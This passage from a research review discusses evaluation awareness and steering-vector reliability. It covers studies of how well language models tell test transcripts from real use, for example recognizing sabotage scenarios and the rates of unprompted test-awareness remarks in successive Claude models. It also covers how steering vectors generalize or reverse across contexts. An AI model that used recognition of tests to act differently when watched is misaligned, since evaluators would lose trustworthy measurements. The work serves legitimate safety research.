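The researchers showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, rather than using probes. On the ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognize, and the models' reasoning often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes they were. Simulating these scenarios better may not make them harder to recognize, because few real users ask for anything similar.

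The real and simulated transcripts still differed in which model had produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real ones, while each judging model had produced its own simulated ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can matter. When six models judged one another's real-use transcripts, which model had produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed. Every judge found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

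### What models can tell when asked

Models may be able to recognize tests despite the problems with probe scores, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. The direct evidence suggests that they can. Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use, and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Those models may have relied partly on format, but this is a weaker objection here than it was for probes. Four lettered options are good evidence of a test, and a model that infers from them that it is being tested has recognized the test. A probe that responds to the layout shows only that the model's activations represent the layout.

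Larger models may also rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain such judgments. Format or artificial-looking details accounted for more than 90% of the reasons given by models with under 5 billion parameters, but only about 60% for models with about 12 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons involved the purpose of the prompt or memory of a particular benchmark. Explanations given on request may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but these results are still a reason not to generalize from small models to large ones.

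Probe scores can make a model seem better or worse at recognizing tests than it is. In Manek's study, Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC of the 11 models, at 0.873, but when asked directly it was right only 50.8% of the time, counting only the 60% of its answers that were usable. Gemma 2 2B had a lower AUROC of 0.756 but was right 77.0% of the time.

When asked directly, a model may work out that it was being tested even if it didn't consider this during the task. Counting its unprompted remarks about being tested doesn't establish what it considered either. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK institute's results for two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate of unprompted remarks about being in a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

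## Steering a model in a changed context

Steering tests the explanation that a direction represents a behavior by adding that direction to a model's activations. If the explanation is right, the model should show more of the behavior in any context. A direction can fail as a probe and still work for steering, as the matched-pair direction for test awareness did in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment.

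### Building a steering vector

Researchers usually build steering vectors from contrasting pairs. To steer a model toward short-sightedness, for example, they might ask whether it prefers 100 dollars in a week (option A) or 10 dollars now (option B). They run the model once with each letter filled in as the answer and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over a few hundred such questions:

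v = (1/n) Σ [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

Here x is a question, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behavior, y⁻ is the other answer, and h is the activation. To steer the model on a new question, they replace the activation h at the same layer with

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behavior.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each about a different behavior or attitude. They measured the model's preference as logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻), where a logit is the score the model gives a possible next token. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the average preference, and called the line's slope the steerability. If the line rises from −2 at λ = −1 to 2 at λ = 1, the steerability is 2.

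### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average slope can hide opposite effects on different questions, so Tan and colleagues also measured the effect on each question separately. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behavior on almost half of the questions, even when the system prompt and question format were the same as those used to build the vector.

Some of this variation came from whether A or B stood for the behavior. The vectors worked better for one letter than for the other, even though the researchers had balanced the training pairs so that each letter stood for the behavior equally often. The favored letter differed between datasets. This preference explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

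### Changing the system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues tested the vectors in new contexts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. For a dataset about believing that no one is watching, the encouraging instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans." They put these instructions in the system prompt or before the user's question. In some tests, they built the vector with an encouraging system prompt and applied it where the user's message discouraged the behavior, or the reverse.

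Steerability in the original and changed contexts had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and 0.694 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, so a behavior that was easy to steer in one context was usually easy to steer in the other. However, a rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so it would still be 1 if every effect shrank by half. Steering was weaker on average in the changed contexts, particularly in Qwen, and some individual results were far above or below their original values.

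The researchers also compared each transferred vector with one built in the new context. Transferred vectors tended to do worse relative to these when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered answers more, but the correlations were modest (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). Tan and colleagues point out that this is inconvenient, since people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

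A vector's direction seems to depend on its context more closely than its usefulness does. The more the model's unsteered answers differed between two prompts, the lower the cosine similarity between the vectors built from them, with correlations of −0.63 and −0.86.

### Seven ways to build a vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they varied only the prompts used to build the vectors. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets from the same collection. Each training prompt included a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, five worked examples, or some combination of these. This gives seven prompt types, because a prompt with none of the three would provide no contrast.

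Steering vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two prompt types the researchers compared. Yet vectors from every prompt type moved the average preference in the intended direction, and no type was clearly best. The preference moved the wrong way on about a third of test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

It may seem odd that nearly perpendicular vectors can work equally well, but the geometry allows it. Let g be the gradient of the model's preference, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that preference fastest. A small push changes the preference by about

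λ g·v

Two steering vectors can be perpendicular to each other while each lies 45° from g. Each then has 71% of the effect of an equally long vector along g. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that one of them will fail.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted in February 2026, extends this work and concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behavior, not because of the training prompt. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others. Results for individual questions were much less consistent. The results of vectors built from five examples alone even correlated negatively with those of many other vectors, so they tended to work best on different questions. The choice of prompt may therefore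 have little effect on average but a considerable effect on any one input.

### Predicting when steering will work

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which datasets are steerable. One is the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. If the differences point in many directions, they largely cancel when averaged. In the thesis, the differences were typically about twice as long as the final vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the average cosine would be about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

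The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √( ½(σ₊² + σ₋²) )

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives a d′ of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

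These measures are useful for comparing behaviors but less useful for choosing a training prompt. Adding instructions or examples made the differences agree more closely, and for some prompt types just ten pairs gave almost the same vector as the full training set, but those vectors were no more reliable. Perhaps the differences agreed partly because every pair contained the same contrasting instructions, which would increase agreement without improving the steering.

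The thesis tested only one model, on multiple-choice questions, and Braun notes that the correlations don't establish a cause. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also correlate with steerability across several model families, after controlling for major confounders. Moving beyond multiple choice seems harder. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts asking for particular styles. The intended traits appeared significantly less when the vectors were applied to summarizing text and writing emails.

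### Opposite effects in one conversation

Weak steering is easier to manage than steering that reverses. Lampinen and colleagues found that their factuality probe reversed on questions about chakras after a conversation on that topic. They also tried steering the model before and after their scripted conversations. They used general questions to fit a new direction, at the token before the answer, that predicted whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". As with the probe, the fitting data included opposite-day prompts.

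With no earlier text, pushing along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". The correct answers were evenly divided between "Yes" and "No", so a researcher who tracked only overall accuracy could have missed the reversal.

Rotation could cause this, as it could with a frozen probe. Since v stays fixed, the effect λ g·v changes sign if the conversation turns g more than 90° away from v. Tan and colleagues make the related point that a model can respond roughly linearly to a steering direction near the activations from one kind of prompt without doing so everywhere. Success on familiar prompts therefore supports only the claim that the response is roughly linear near those prompts' activations.

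The reversal didn't occur in the conversation about consciousness, where steering had similar effects with and without the earlier text. A researcher who had tested only that conversation might have concluded that the direction was safe to use in long contexts. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show whether their factuality direction influences the model's answers, because activations before and after an answer play different roles. The experiment shows that an intervention's effect can reverse, but two conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

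### Adding up steering and evidence

A theory of how context and steering combine might predict such changes. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose one based on Bayes' rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave models up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes/no questions as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then asked another question while steering the models toward or away from that persona.

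In their account, the model starts with prior odds that the persona applies, and each example adds evidence for it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so their logarithms add. Steering changes the prior. To justify this, the researchers assume that the log-odds of the persona are a linear function of the activation, d·h plus a constant, where d is the persona's direction. Replacing h with h + λd then adds λ‖d‖² to the log-odds, whatever the text says. The full model is

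log-odds = b + aλ + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. The last term is the evidence, and with α between 0 and 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Suppose b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. With four examples and no steering, the log-odds are −4 + 2 = −2, a probability of 11.9%. Steering with λ = 1 adds 2, which raises the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%.

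| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Log-odds, λ = 1 | Probability, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 50.0% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 64 | 4 | 98.2% | 6 | 99.8% |

The push always adds 2 to the log-odds, but it raises the probability by 38 points after four examples and by less than 2 after 64. An intervention that seems to work in one context and do almost nothing in another may therefore have the same underlying effect in both. The model also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona's answer to become the more likely one:

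N* = [ −(aλ + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

Here that takes 16 examples without steering, 4 with λ = 1 and 36 with λ = −1.

### How well the model predicts

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, then predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities, averaged over five personas, and 0.97 for N*. The correlations for the probabilities were 0.97 or 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. In a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

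These are good predictions from four constants, though the test was fairly easy. The researchers left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time, so the fitting data usually included both weaker and stronger steering. The equation is also an ordinary logistic curve with an adjustable exponent on N. Its success shows that examples and steering add up in log-odds, but other theories could predict that too. The equation failed with very strong steering, where the probabilities approached 50% even after many examples.

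The equation describes averages better than single inputs. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference that Tan and colleagues measured, so the constant a is what they call steerability. If a were the same for every input, as the theory implies, steering would move every question in the same direction, but in experiments by Braun and colleagues about a third moved the wrong way. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 100 sequences of examples before fitting, which would hide such differences, and they acknowledge that their model fits averages best.

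For the same reason, the model can describe changes in the strength of steering but not reversals. Enough examples can change which answer is more likely, but steering with a positive a always raises the log-odds. The chakras result would require a to be positive before the conversation and negative after it. Researchers could let a depend on the context, but the equation doesn't predict its value in a new conversation, so they would have to measure it there.

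One of the study's exploratory results also suggests that a single fixed direction is too simple an account. When Bigelow and colleagues added one example to the prompts used to build a steering vector, the new vector's cosine similarity with the original dropped suddenly. After they scaled the vectors to equal length, those built with examples steered less strongly than the one built without. They don't yet have an explanation for this.
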